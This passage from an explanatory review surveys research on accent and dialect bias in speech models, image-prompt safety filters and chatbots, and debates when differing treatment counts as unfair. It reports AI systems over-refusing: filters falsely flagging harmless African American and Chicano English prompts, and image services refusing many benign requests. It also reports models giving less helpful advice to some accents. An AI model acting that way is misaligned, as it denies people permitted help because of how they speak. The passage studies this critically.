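Here *p*(*o*) is the share of answers that went to option *o*. *H* is 0 if the model always chose the same option and 1 if it spread its answers evenly over all four. The researchers calculated *H* separately for each accent and averaged the differences between pairs of accents. For English questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's *H* differed by an average of 0.06 between accents and 0.10 between option orders.

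This measure can miss differences between accents. A model that always chose A for American speakers and always chose B for Indian speakers would have an *H* of 0 for both, so the difference would also be 0. A separate measure of agreement detects such changes. It is 1 when answers never change and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Agreement across accents was roughly 0.4 to 0.8, so some answers changed with the accent. Agreement between the male and female voices was in the same range, so some of the changes may come from switching to any new recording.

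Wei and colleagues also told two models to transcribe each question before answering. The models' answers became more consistent across accents, which supports the idea that accent can influence a model through audio in ways it can't through a transcript. Developers could use transcription as a partial fix, but it wouldn't help with dialect grammar, which stays in the transcript. In text experiments by Hofmann and colleagues, dialect grammar was enough to trigger prejudice.

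The small effect of accent that Wei and colleagues found seems to conflict with the audit of gpt-realtime-2, which found lower accuracy for speakers with a Mandarin accent. One likely reason is that Wei and colleagues included no second-language accent as strong as many real ones. Another is that software generated most of their voices. For 91% of the English clips, at least one of two recognisers made no errors, which is much better than recognisers usually do on real accented speech. The researchers repeated the test with voices cloned from three real speakers and got similar results, but a cloned voice may not keep everything that makes accented speech hard to recognise.

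*VoiceBBQ* (2025), a spoken test of social stereotypes, also found mostly small differences between US and UK accents in two open models. The exception was LLaMA-Omni on questions that combined race and social class. When the question contained enough information to answer, the model was right 39% of the time with a US accent and 63% with a UK accent. When it didn't, and "can't tell" was the right answer, accuracy was 100% with the US accent and 84% with the UK accent. LLaMA-Omni seems to have been more inclined to answer "can't tell" for the US accent, rather than worse at understanding it.

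### Opinions about the speaker

Multiple-choice questions give a model little room to express an opinion of the speaker. VIBE, the test Lin and colleagues used to show that hobby suggestions vary with accent, has five open-ended tasks. The model receives a recording and is asked to suggest hobbies, review the speaker as a job candidate, write a story for the speaker, assess the speaker for a film role, or profile the speaker as a customer in a luxury shop. Another language model then extracts details such as hobbies or occupations from the answer. A human checker agreed with 97.2% of 2,280 sampled details.

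Lin and colleagues scored how much these details differed between groups of speakers:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{100}{1 - \frac{1}{k}} \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g=1}^{k}\frac{1}{2}\sum_{v}\left|P_g(v) - \bar{P}(v)\right|$$

Here *k* is the number of groups, *P<sub>g</sub>*(*v*) is the share of group *g*'s answers that contain detail *v*, and *P̄*(*v*) is the average of that share across groups. The score is 0 if every group gets the same mix of answers and 100 if no two groups share any.

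Suppose a model suggests only cooking or hiking to six groups. It suggests cooking 60% of the time to three groups and 40% of the time to the other three, so every group is 0.1 away from the average. Dividing by 5/6 and multiplying by 100 gives a score of 12, about the average that Lin and colleagues found for hobby advice.

Like Cramér's V in the skin tone experiment, this score can't be negative, so chance differences inflate it. The researchers tested for chance by shuffling speakers between accent groups 10,000 times and recalculating the score each time. They moved all of a speaker's recordings together, because otherwise one person with an unusually deep voice and 400 recordings would count as 400 independent pieces of evidence about an accent. They also corrected for the number of tests, since about 6 in 120 would look significant at the 5% level by chance.

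The recordings come from two collections of English speech by non-native speakers. One has a single recording from each of 406 speakers, and the other, L2-ARCTIC, has 400 sentences from each of 24. The table gives the average score across 12 models and the number of models with a significant effect.

| Task | Score, 406 speakers | Significant models | Score, 24 speakers | Significant models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
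| Hobby advice | 12.3 | 6 | 8.3 | 7 |
| Luxury shopping | 11.7 | 3 | 6.3 | 8 |
| Story | 9.9 | 6 | 6.0 | 7 |
| Film role | 8.3 | 3 | 4.6 | 9 |
| Job review | 2.3 | 1 | 2.0 | 7 |

Only 19 of the 60 results for the 406 speakers are statistically significant, and some high scores are not. One version of Google's Gemma scored 16.4 for hobby advice, which was not significant, while Step-2-mini's score of 5.6 was. The L2-ARCTIC scores are probably lower partly because averaging over 400 sentences per speaker removes more of the noise.

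The results for individual models are also unstable. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the highest score for hobby advice with the 406 speakers (22.5), but none of its results on L2-ARCTIC were significant. Still, models that scored high on one collection tended to score high on the other, so the effect is unlikely to be just noise.

The low scores for job reviews are weak evidence that a model would treat real applicants equally. All 406 speakers read a paragraph asking someone called Stella to bring items from a shop, and the models had to treat it as an interview answer. Four models scored zero, and most gave a stock review of average competence and average pay, whereas a real interview would give them far more to comment on.

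The high scores show that the suggested hobbies varied with accent, but not whether the suggestions were stereotyped. Lin and colleagues give examples of stereotypes only for gender, such as one model suggesting yoga and cooking more often to women and martial arts more often to men.

### Less helpful advice for some accents

In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) asked whether people with different accents get equally helpful advice. They cloned the voices of 12 people, a man and a woman for each of six accents, and had each voice ask each of 40 questions once with hesitations and once without. Three models answered each recording, giving 2,880 answers.

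Gemini 3 Flash, acting as a judge, rated the text of each answer from 1 to 5 without knowing the speaker's accent. Its ratings showed no significant effect of accent on helpfulness. When it compared answers in pairs, those to Eastern European speakers lost 192 times and won 142. This difference is statistically significant, but each answer appeared in several pairs, so the evidence is weaker than the same result from independent comparisons would be.

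Eighteen people then chose the most and least helpful of four answers at a time. They rated answers to Eastern European and Chinese speakers significantly lower than answers to US speakers. From their choices, the researchers estimated a "worth" for each accent. The chance that a rater prefers an answer to accent *a* over one to accent *b* is:

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{w_a}{w_a + w_b}$$

The worth was 0.202 for US English and 0.114 for Eastern European, so raters would prefer the answer given to the US speaker about 64% of the time. Indian English had the highest worth (0.249), well above southern British English (0.152), so native accents did not always do better.

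The models were equally polite to all groups but gave some groups more specific advice than others. The AI judge gave 879 answers a rating of 1 or 2. OmniVinci and LFM2-Audio produced 875 of these, and Qwen3-Omni, the strongest model, produced the other four.

At least some of LFM2-Audio's gap may come from misunderstanding. Its word error rate was 57% for Eastern European voices, which received its least helpful answers, and 15% for southern British voices, which received its most helpful ones. The error rates are hard to interpret because the model sometimes answered questions it was told to transcribe. The other two models transcribed all the accents about equally well.

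The study also used only one voice for each combination of accent and gender, so its results can't separate the effect of an accent from the effect of a particular person's voice. The Eastern European woman received the lowest ratings, but another woman with the same accent might have received higher ones.

### Decisions and recommendations

*Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on yes-or-no decisions about interviews, awards and work assignments, and on recommendations of courses, jobs and entertainment. Software from ElevenLabs read the same requests aloud in US, UK, Indian, Australian and African accents.

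For decisions, they measured how much a model's answer to the same request differed between accents and reported the score for the accent with the largest difference. The average was 0.05 for Qwen2.5-Omni, 0.07 for GPT-4o Audio, 0.10 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.14 for GLM-4-Voice. If each recording gets a fixed yes or no, a score of 0.10 means the decision changed in about 10% of comparisons. Age and gender had larger effects in every model.

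The score counts changes in either direction, so it doesn't show that a model favoured any accent. The paper also reports no significance test, and it doesn't compare two voices with the same accent, which would show how often decisions change for reasons other than accent.

For recommendations, accent had the largest effect of the three attributes in every model except GPT-4o Audio. This evidence is weaker, partly because of how the score works. It is the gap between the most and least similar pairs of recommendation lists, and it tends to rise with the number of groups compared, which was five for accent but only two each for gender and age. The published formula also can't produce a score above about 0.41 for lists of ten keywords, yet the averages for accent range from 0.47 to 0.71. The researchers must have calculated them differently, so the values are hard to interpret.

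### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Voices | What the researchers compared | Effect of accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Mostly synthetic | Multiple-choice answers | Small |
| Lin and colleagues | Human recordings | Details in open-ended answers | Larger in hobby advice than in job reviews |
| Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues | Cloned | Helpfulness of advice | Significant for human raters, mostly not for the AI judge |
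| Wu and colleagues | Synthetic | Decisions and recommendations | Smaller than age or gender in decisions |

The task clearly accounts for some of the disagreement. Lin and colleagues used the same voices and models for every task, and the average score still ranged from about 2 to 12. A model has much more freedom when asked to suggest hobbies than when asked a question with one correct answer. The studies also measure different things. A model could suggest cooking to one group and hiking to another and be equally helpful to both.

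The choice of judge can also affect the result. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues gave human raters and an AI judge answers from the same pool, but only the humans' best-and-worst choices differed significantly between accents. A developer who used only the AI judge's ratings might have concluded that the models treated all six accents equally.

Whether the voices are real or synthetic probably affects the results, but nobody has tested this directly by giving the same models the same tasks in both. There are signs that cloning weakened the accents in *The Voice Behind the Words*. Whisper's error rate was between 10.8% and 11.5% for all six accents, whereas real accents usually produce much larger differences. When the researchers asked the three models to name the accent, 95% of the answers were mainstream US English. The models may default to that answer, but weak accents would also explain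 it. If synthetic voices weaken accents, tests that use them will tend to underestimate bias.

### Native dialects in speech language models

Researchers have tested speech language models on second-language accents more than on native dialects. None of the four studies in the table included AAE, the dialect with the most evidence of bias in text models. The "African" accent in the study by Wu and colleagues is not AAE. A model that reacts little to an Indian or Korean accent could still react strongly to AAE, whose speakers face different stereotypes.

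Research on native dialects is more advanced in other languages, but it mostly measures understanding. Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, divided each model's performance on dialect by its performance on standard Japanese. A model that scored 60 on dialect and 80 on standard Japanese would get 0.75. Speech models tended to do well on this measure when the corresponding text models did. Training on dialect data and adjusting the speech encoder each helped.

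This suggests that a developer could use a cheap text test to spot some weaknesses before recording any speech. A text test can't replace a speech test, because text contains no pronunciation. It is also unknown whether prejudice carries over from text to speech as understanding does.

### Accents in the voices that models produce

Many of these products also reply aloud, and the voice they use may represent some accents poorly. *It's not a representation of me* (2025) studied the commercial voice services Speechify and ElevenLabs, including a survey of voice quality with 250 responses. According to Liang and Wassink's summary, users felt unrepresented by services that don't accommodate how they speak. This finding describes how people experienced the voices and doesn't measure how accurately the services reproduced each accent.

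Listeners' own accents make such measurements difficult. In *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026), people rated how natural real and synthetic recordings sounded. Sharing the speaker's accent made no significant difference to ratings of real recordings. When the researchers included synthetic speech, listeners rated voices with their own accent higher.

Most of the listeners were in the United States, and the researchers suspect, but did not test, that systems trained mainly on US English produce speech that sounds more natural to Americans. If they are right, a developer that relies on American raters could approve a synthetic Scottish or Indian voice that Scottish or Indian listeners would find unnatural.

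## How safety filters treat harmless requests written in dialect

An image service can also fail dialect speakers by refusing harmless requests. Some safety filters flag a request more often when it is written in African American English (AAE) or Chicano English than in Standard American English (SAE). The evidence comes mostly from free filters, and nobody appears to have published a dialect test of the filters inside a commercial image service.

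### Where the filters sit

Large services check a request at several points. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model first compares the request with the company's policies and refuses it if it seems to break them. A second model then checks all the text and images sent to the generator, and later the finished picture. Dialect could directly affect the first two checks, which process the user's text. It should matter less in the last, which mainly concerns what the picture shows.

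A developer who builds a service from open models may use a simpler text classifier, which gives each prompt a score, often between 0 and 1. The service refuses prompts that score above a threshold. Other safeguards work inside the generator and change the picture instead of refusing the request, so a harmless request may produce the wrong picture.

### How a classifier learns to treat dialect as a sign of harm

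A text classifier learns from examples people have labelled harmful or harmless. If a word appears mostly in the harmful examples, the classifier learns to associate the word itself with harm. This is especially likely for dialect words because training data mostly in SAE contains few harmless uses of them.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2021 test of four hate-speech detectors that fits this explanation. The detectors classified harmless swearing almost perfectly, but correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs. Training data contains many examples of harmless swearing but few of group members using a slur among themselves in a friendly way.

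Researchers first found this problem with AAE in social media filters. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on about 25,000 labelled tweets. It wrongly marked 46.3% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of inoffensive tweets in the English typical of white Americans. The two groups of tweets didn't match in content, so dialect may not explain the whole gap. But a public tool called Perspective also scored "I saw his ass yesterday" as 95% toxic and "I saw him yesterday" as 6%, although AAE speakers understand the first as harmless.

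The labels were part of the cause. When Sap and colleagues showed people tweets in African American English without any background, people answered that the tweet could offend somebody 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when the researchers told people the tweet's likely dialect and asked them to consider what it suggested about the author's race.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found bias in the same direction in classifiers trained on five different collections of tweets. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to detect abuse while ignoring signs of AAE. This substantially reduced false positives on AAE and barely affected how well the classifier detected hate speech.

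### False positives in five dialects

In August 2026, Kim and colleagues published an audit of filters for image prompts. They took 2,400 captions of ordinary photographs, split evenly among animals, food, home scenes, people, landscapes and vehicles. GPT-5.4 expanded each caption into a detailed prompt and then rewrote it in five dialects. The prompts were all harmless, so every flag was a false positive.

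A free filter called NSFW-T (for "not safe for work") wrongly flagged 15.6% of the SAE prompts. Its false positive rate was higher for Chicano English (43.8%), AAE (32.4%) and Singaporean English (21.3%). The rate was almost unchanged for Indian English (15.7%) and lower for Jamaican English (8.0%), so the filter didn't penalise non-standard English in general.

NSFW-T is also a poor filter for this purpose, since it flagged almost one in six ordinary photo descriptions even in SAE. It appears to be the classifier from michellejieli's *Fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa-base for NSFW Classification*, which was trained on 14,317 Reddit posts to detect "inappropriate and unprofessional" text. Such a filter might well react to casual wording in an innocent request.

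OpenAI's moderation service, which developers can use to screen text, showed no such rise. It flagged five of the 2,400 SAE prompts and between two and six in each dialect. Filters can also miss harmful content written in dialect, so Sabadin and colleagues recommend evaluating missed harmful content and wrongly flagged harmless content together.

### Dialect features or unfamiliar spelling

A filter might flag "sittin" only because it looks like a misspelling. To test this, Kim and colleagues added random typing errors to the SAE prompts. They used software to replace, delete or swap letters until each prompt was as far from the original as the dialect version was, measured with CLIP, the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They made five such versions of each prompt and averaged the results.

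One prompt described a little girl at a dining table with a plate of pizza. NSFW-T scored it at 0.07 in SAE and 0.90 in Chicano English, where it began "lil girl sittin at the dinner table". The five versions with typing errors all scored between 0.02 and 0.07.

The table gives false positive rates for NSFW-T and LatentGuard, an open filter that compares each prompt with a set of harmful concepts. The rates for typing errors are the SAE rates plus the published changes.

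| Variety | NSFW-T, dialect | NSFW-T, typing errors | LatentGuard, dialect | LatentGuard, typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 32.4% | 15.6% | 8.1% | 6.9% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 15.5% | 2.8% | 7.3% |
| Singaporean English | 21.3% | 16.0% | 8.6% | 7.2% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 15.7% | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 15.4% | 6.5% | 8.9% |
| SAE, for comparison | 15.6% | | 3.8% | |

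Typing errors barely changed NSFW-T's false positive rate, so unfamiliar spelling doesn't explain its gaps of 17 points for AAE and 28 for Chicano English. NSFW-T also flagged Jamaican English prompts, such as "Likkle gyal siddung a dining table", about half as often as SAE prompts, whereas a filter that reacted to unfamiliar spelling should have flagged them more often.

For LatentGuard, by contrast, typing errors raised the false positive rate in every row, and for three of the five dialects they raised it more than the dialect did. Kim and colleagues conclude that the filters react to dialect and not to unfamiliar text in general, but for harmless prompts only NSFW-T's results clearly support this.

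The control also doesn't account for informality. The Chicano English version of a prompt about a train ended with "all glowing and stuff", where the SAE version had "glowing, dusk ambience". "And stuff" makes the prompt more casual, but people say it in many varieties of English. Testing an informal SAE version of each prompt would show how much of the gap comes from casual wording. If most of it does, the filter would also block harmless requests from people who write casually in SAE, but dialect speakers would still have theirs blocked.

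### Safeguards inside the generator

Kim and colleagues also tested two safeguards that work inside Stable Diffusion 1.4. One, PromptGuard, attaches a learned safety signal to the encoded prompt. The researchers scored how well each harmless picture matched the SAE prompt with and without the safeguard, and counted the picture as spoiled if the score fell by more than 0.1. PromptGuard spoiled the pictures for 20% of SAE prompts, 40% of Indian English prompts and 50% of Chicano English prompts, with the other dialects in between. Indian English speakers would therefore get worse results from PromptGuard, although NSFW-T treated them much like SAE speakers.

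Poorer picture quality or a different layout can also lower the score, so these figures are only a rough measure of unwanted censorship. The other safeguard, Safe Latent Diffusion, steers the picture itself away from harmful content while the generator removes noise. It spoiled at most 1% of the pictures in any variety.

Kim and colleagues call the generator without safeguards "largely dialect-agnostic" because dialect barely changed how much harmful content image classifiers detected in its pictures. This finding is compatible with the changes in skin tone in *DrawL* and the wrong pictures in *DialectGen*, since neither would count as harmful content.

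The audit includes a rough check of what the pictures showed. Pictures from the SAE and dialect versions of a harmless prompt had an average similarity of 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the dialect, while pictures from different prompts in the same category averaged 0.65. The generator therefore usually drew roughly the same scene for both versions. But a score for a whole picture could easily miss a change in one person's skin tone. The prompts were also long, and in *DialectGen* dialect words were less of a problem in long prompts. The paper's claim that the generator is "clean" therefore goes too far.

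### Training filters on more dialect

To test whether training data could cause the gap, Kim and colleagues trained filters from a small language model, varying the share of training prompts written in dialect while keeping the total number the same. When all the prompts were in SAE, false positive rates for the dialects differed from the SAE rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points. The difference fell to 5.2 points with 0.5% dialect prompts and to 0.1 points with 1%. Training on equal shares of all six varieties eliminated the difference.

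One percent was only about 40 prompts, so the repair seems to need little dialect data. The researchers also found a partial fix for developers with even less. When 0.5% of the prompts were in dialect, showing the filter equal numbers of prompts from each group during training reduced the difference from 5.2 to 3.0 points, but results varied widely between training runs when dialect was this scarce.

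Overall accuracy would have hidden the problem, because the filters trained only on SAE classified 95% of all prompts correctly but only 68% in the group where they were least accurate.

The experiment probably makes the problem look easier to fix than it is. The same language model wrote the dialect prompts for training and testing, so a filter could learn patterns in that model's writing. The harmless prompts also came from a different collection than the harmful ones, and many were lists of photographic terms such as "35mm lens". A filter could rely partly on these differences in style to separate harmful from harmless prompts, which may be why the best versions were almost 100% accurate. The experiment also doesn't show why NSFW-T has its gap, because its developer trained it on Reddit posts, not SAE image prompts.

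*DIA-HARM* (Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026), a study of disinformation detectors, found that training this kind of filter on dialect text can increase false positives. The researchers tested 16 detectors on 50 English dialects, which they simulated with software that applies grammatical rules to existing texts. When they trained detectors on dialect text alone, false positive rates were higher for 43 of the dialects than for SAE, and the average difference was 4.7 points. When they added SAE text to the training data, the rates were higher for all 50 dialects, and the average difference was 11.3 points. One older detector, with a difference of 43.5 points, accounted for much of the 11.3-point average.

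Dialect training still improved some detectors overall. One, RoBERTa, rose from 87.3 to 97.1 on a combined accuracy score out of 100. A developer who looked only at that score could miss an increase in false positives. Raising the confidence threshold wouldn't help much, because the detectors were over 95% confident in 81% of the false positives.

It isn't clear why the two studies disagree. Judging whether a news story is false is a different task from judging whether a picture would be harmful, and both studies used artificial dialect. Lucas and colleagues recommend testing detectors before deployment and setting a minimum score for each family of dialects, which would show whether a fix had worked.

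### Commercial image services

These results may not apply to the filters in current commercial products. OpenAI's moderation service is separate from the checks in ChatGPT's image generator, and Kim and colleagues did not test any commercial image service. The generator they used dates from 2022. Native speakers did not check the machine-translated prompts. Instead, a second model translated them back into SAE, and an automatic judge rated at least 93% of the harmless prompts in each dialect as having the same meaning. Translating a prompt back can remove casual phrases that the first translation added, so this check could miss the wording that triggered a filter.

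Commercial services do refuse harmless requests for reasons other than dialect. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested image generators on harmless prompts designed to look risky, such as a request for a tutorial on destroying buildings in Minecraft with fireworks. The same generator, DALL-E 3, refused 88% of the prompts that touched on individual privacy through ChatGPT but only 7.5% through the developer interface. Generators that gave safer responses to harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, so simply relaxing a filter to help dialect speakers might make a product less safe.

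Newer services differ just as widely. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated images, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for GPT Image 2. The prompts Nano Banana 2 refused included neutral ones about Persian people and about the treatment of women in Bangladesh. Neither study varied dialect, but a service that refuses many harmless requests has more room for a large dialect gap. Developers could test their own products for such a gap with the prompts Kim and colleagues have published, since refusals are much easier to count than changes in skin tone.

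## Which differences in treatment count as faults

A test can show that a model's output changes with the user's dialect, but the test's designer still has to decide whether the change is a fault. If a user asks for a picture of "kicks", meaning shoes, and the model draws somebody kicking, that is plainly a fault. A chatbot that replies to a Scottish user in Scottish English is harder to judge, because some users would like this and others would find it patronising.

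### Invariance and adaptation

Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023), in *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, describe two rival assumptions about what makes a language system fair. Invariance requires the system to behave identically towards different social groups, while adaptation requires its behaviour to vary between them. For dialect, strict invariance can be written as:

$$P(y \mid m, v_1) = P(y \mid m, v_2)$$

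Here *m* is the meaning of a request, *v*₁ and *v*₂ are two language varieties, and *P* is the probability that the model produces output *y*. The equation compares probabilities because the model can produce different outputs from the same prompt.

A designer can also apply this rule to a single property of the output. Suppose a chatbot tells one user "Yes, this jacket is machine washable" and another "Yeah, you can machine wash it". The answers are equally accurate despite their different wording, so the designer could require equal accuracy and still allow the style to vary.

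The best argument for invariance is that a user's dialect usually doesn't affect what they need. The answer to a maths question, for example, is the same in every dialect. Users also can't easily detect unequal treatment, because they see only their own results. Invariance is also easy to test by swapping one group for another and checking whether the output changes. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that this is partly why researchers favour it. VIBE, the test of speech models, is built on the assumption of invariance, since it counts any difference between accents towards its score.

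The best argument for adaptation is that giving everyone the same output isn't neutral if that output already suits one group. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, gave GPT-3.5 about 50 messages in each of ten varieties of English and counted distinctive features of each variety in the messages and the replies. For Standard American English (SAE), the replies had 78% as many of these features as the messages, compared with 3% for African American English (AAE) and 2% for Jamaican English. The model was already replying to SAE users in their own variety, but not to most other users.

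Dialect can be a clue to what the user needs. A tenant who asks about a "flat" probably doesn't live in the United States, so advice based on American law could be wrong. But the model could ask where the tenant lives, which is safer than guessing.

### The people in generated images

Williams and colleagues apply both ways of thinking to their finding that AAE prompts shifted skin tones in Stable Diffusion's images. In the model's defence, they argue that it may have learned this link from captions on blogs and Reddit, where people tend to write informally. They add that users may find pictures of people who share their dialect more relatable and trust the model more.

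The argument about captions explains the shift but doesn't justify it, since training data could explain almost any stereotype. For example, Williams and colleagues cite earlier work in which Stable Diffusion drew a mud hut for "an African man and his house" and an upper-middle-class home for an American man. The argument also relies on conflating the person who writes a prompt with the person it describes. A user's dialect may be reasonable evidence of what the user looks like, which would matter for "a picture of me at the beach", but it is very weak evidence of what a surgeon should look like.

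The argument about personalisation is better, because users might like the result whatever caused it, but dialect would be an unreliable way to personalise images. In the experiment, "finna" made people's skin much darker in the images, while "ain't" made it slightly lighter. "A doctor about to perform a surgery" contains no AAE features, so an AAE speaker who typed it would get the same pictures as anybody else. Speakers who switch to SAE to make themselves understood would lose the personalisation too. *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) also cites an estimate that only about 80% of Black Americans speak AAE.

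People outside the group also borrow its dialect. If a white teenager types "finna" because his friends say it, a model that responds with images of darker-skinned people hasn't personalised them to him. If another user exaggerates AAE to mock Black people, the same response illustrates the mockery. A generator given only the prompt can't reliably distinguish either user from a native speaker. Williams and colleagues worry that such images would further entrench stereotypes about the dialect's speakers. That depends on what the prompt describes, since a picture of a darker-skinned doctor is unlikely to reinforce a demeaning stereotype. But borrowed dialect still undermines the claim that the model is responding to who the user is.

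The objection about the Black doctor is even stronger. If a model draws dark-skinned doctors mainly for AAE prompts, people who write in SAE rarely see one, and a Black user usually has to write in AAE to get one. Williams and colleagues regard this as a form of erasure.

However, invariance alone wouldn't solve this problem, because a developer could achieve it by making AAE prompts produce as many light-skinned people as SAE prompts do. In Balestri's audit, newer generators drew mostly white people. Extending that mix to every dialect would leave Black users with fewer pictures of people like themselves. A sensible standard would therefore require the same mix of people for both dialects and require that mix to be reasonable. People disagree about what is reasonable. The mix could match a country's population or the actual workforce in an occupation, or it could represent all skin tones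 equally.

### Fairness that requires noticing differences

Wang and colleagues argue that researchers too often treat any difference between groups as unfair. They reviewed 37 sets of fairness tests for language models and found that 32 of them gave models higher scores for treating groups alike. But equal treatment can produce absurd results, such as the racially diverse Nazis that Google's Gemini drew in 2024.

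One classification divides fairness tests into three kinds. Descriptive tests cover facts, normative tests cover values, and correlation tests measure associations without specifying whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. *DrawL* fits the third kind, because a prompt for "a doctor" doesn't specify whether the picture should reflect the current medical profession. Generating more images would measure the shift in skin tone more precisely, but it couldn't show whether the shift was wrong.

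For such cases, Wang and colleagues suggest letting the user decide. Their example is Google Translate, which offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", whose pronoun has no gender. An image generator could similarly vary the people in a batch of pictures and let the user choose a picture.

They also wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions to test whether models notice differences when they should. In one, a clothing shop bans employees from wearing anything on their heads, and the model has to say whether the shop could refuse to let a job candidate wear a baseball cap or a hijab. US law generally requires employers to accommodate religious practice, so the right answer is the baseball cap. Half of the questions require the model to distinguish between groups, and the other half require it to treat them alike. The researchers calculated two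 scores:

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{A+B+C} \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+D+E}$$

On questions where the groups differ, *A* counts the times the model picked the right group, *B* the times it picked the wrong one, and *C* the times it answered that there was no difference. On questions where it should have treated the groups alike, *D* and *E* count the times it picked one group or the other. Suppose a model picks the right group on 600 of 1,000 questions where the groups differ, and picks a group on 200 of 1,000 questions where they don't. Its DiffAware score is 600 / 1,000, or 0.6, and its CtxtAware score is 600 / (600 + 200), or 0.75.

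GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on two popular older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Telling models to be unbiased usually lowered DiffAware. One model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then changed its answer when told to be fair. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware.

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They told ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, to decide whether group membership mattered before answering. This method gave the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. However, correcting a model's first decision sometimes failed to improve its final answer or made it worse.

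Neither study tested dialect, but models can make both kinds of error with it. A model may ignore dialect and draw a blurry man when a Singaporean uses "blur" to mean "confused". It may also give dialect too much weight and rate the same speaker as less suited to a job. Zhou and colleagues faced a similar trade-off when they retrained a text encoder to understand dialect words.

Whether a difference in treatment is a fault depends largely on what the model uses dialect for. Using dialect to work out what somebody means is part of understanding the request, but using it to judge what they are like, or how good an answer they deserve, is much harder to defend. A test of invariance should hold the meaning of a request constant, because the same words can require different outputs in different dialects.

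### What people expect of language systems

Lucy and colleagues asked 491 people in the United States what they expected from reply suggestions, the short ready-made answers that email and messaging apps offer. In five experiments, they varied the names, parental titles, countries, dialect or informal style in a message.

In the dialect experiment, 69 participants saw messages such as "Don't bring nothing. I don't need your help in this kitchen", or the same message with "anything" instead of "nothing", and judged two possible replies. They also said whether suggestions should depend on the dialect of a message. About as many answered "never" as "always", and the researchers call dialect a polarising case. Speakers of African American English (AAE) were 21.6% more likely than others to answer "sometimes" or "always", but there were only 14 of them, so two or three people could account for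 the difference.

Across the experiments, supporters of adaptation wanted replies to sound natural and to match the way the sender wrote. Some opponents wanted "grammatically correct" replies, though AAE has its own grammar. Others thought that AI would adapt badly or make false assumptions about people, and one warned that dialect from an outsider could offend. When participants wrote their own replies to the AAE messages, almost none used AAE. Most of them didn't speak it, so their replies are weak evidence of what AAE speakers would want.

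### Whether dialect speakers want replies in dialect

In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study with 498 Black Americans who used AAE. Participants watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. For each question, a simulated AI agent gave the opening words of an answer, and participants chose whether to use its response or work out the answer themselves. One agent used SAE ("Of course, I think it's...") and the other used AAE ("Fa sho, I feel like it's...").

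The main analysis covered the 399 participants who clearly recognised which agent used AAE. About 70% of them preferred the SAE agent. They also trusted it more and found it less frustrating, though these differences were small. They accepted its help 72% of the time, compared with 68% for the AAE agent.

Some participants thought the AAE agent mocked or stereotyped Black people. One wrote that it "sounds like a joke and not natural", and another objected to AI using AAE, especially if the programmer wasn't Black. The researchers counted 17 comments that called the AAE agent unnatural and 7 that called it disrespectful, but 44 that said it resonated with them. One participant said, "Her answers felt more like me talking." The most common reason for preferring the SAE agent, given in 78 comments, was that it was easier to understand.

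The study can't fully separate dislike of African American English (AAE) from dislike of GPT-4's imitation of it. GPT-4 wrote the phrases, and the researchers kept those that at least four out of five raters identified as AAE. These raters came from all backgrounds and judged which dialect each phrase fitted best, so an exaggerated phrase could pass easily. The agents also never gave a complete answer, so participants had little to judge except style.

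The researchers ran the same experiment with 487 LGBTQ+ people who used Queer slang. Of the 406 in the main analysis, about half preferred the agent that used the slang and half preferred the SAE agent. The researchers suggest that this result may differ from the one for AAE speakers because people often learn AAE at home as children but usually pick up Queer slang later. Whatever the reason, a designer can't assume that speakers of one variety share the preferences of speakers of another.

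Finch and colleagues had three language models rewrite the chatbot's lines in 100 existing conversations, on subjects such as healthcare and shopping, in light, medium or heavy African American English (AAE). Twelve students who regularly used AAE rated the text versions. The chatbot that used Standard American English scored highest on every quality, with especially large leads in trustworthiness and suitability for its role.

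In speech, however, eight students preferred a chatbot with an African American voice to one with a standard American voice, even when both spoke Standard American English. They found the chatbot warmer and more like themselves than the standard one when it used light African American English (AAE), but heavy AAE did worse on most measures. Finch and colleagues think the many altered spellings used to suggest pronunciation made the heavy version exaggerated and offensive.

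The benefits of the African American voice were modest, and the researchers used only one speaker for each accent, so the students may have liked that speaker's voice rather than the accent. The researchers also left the human user's lines unchanged and gave the user a standard American voice, so the students judged a chatbot that used AAE with somebody who didn't. That might seem odd even to students who would welcome AAE in their own conversations.

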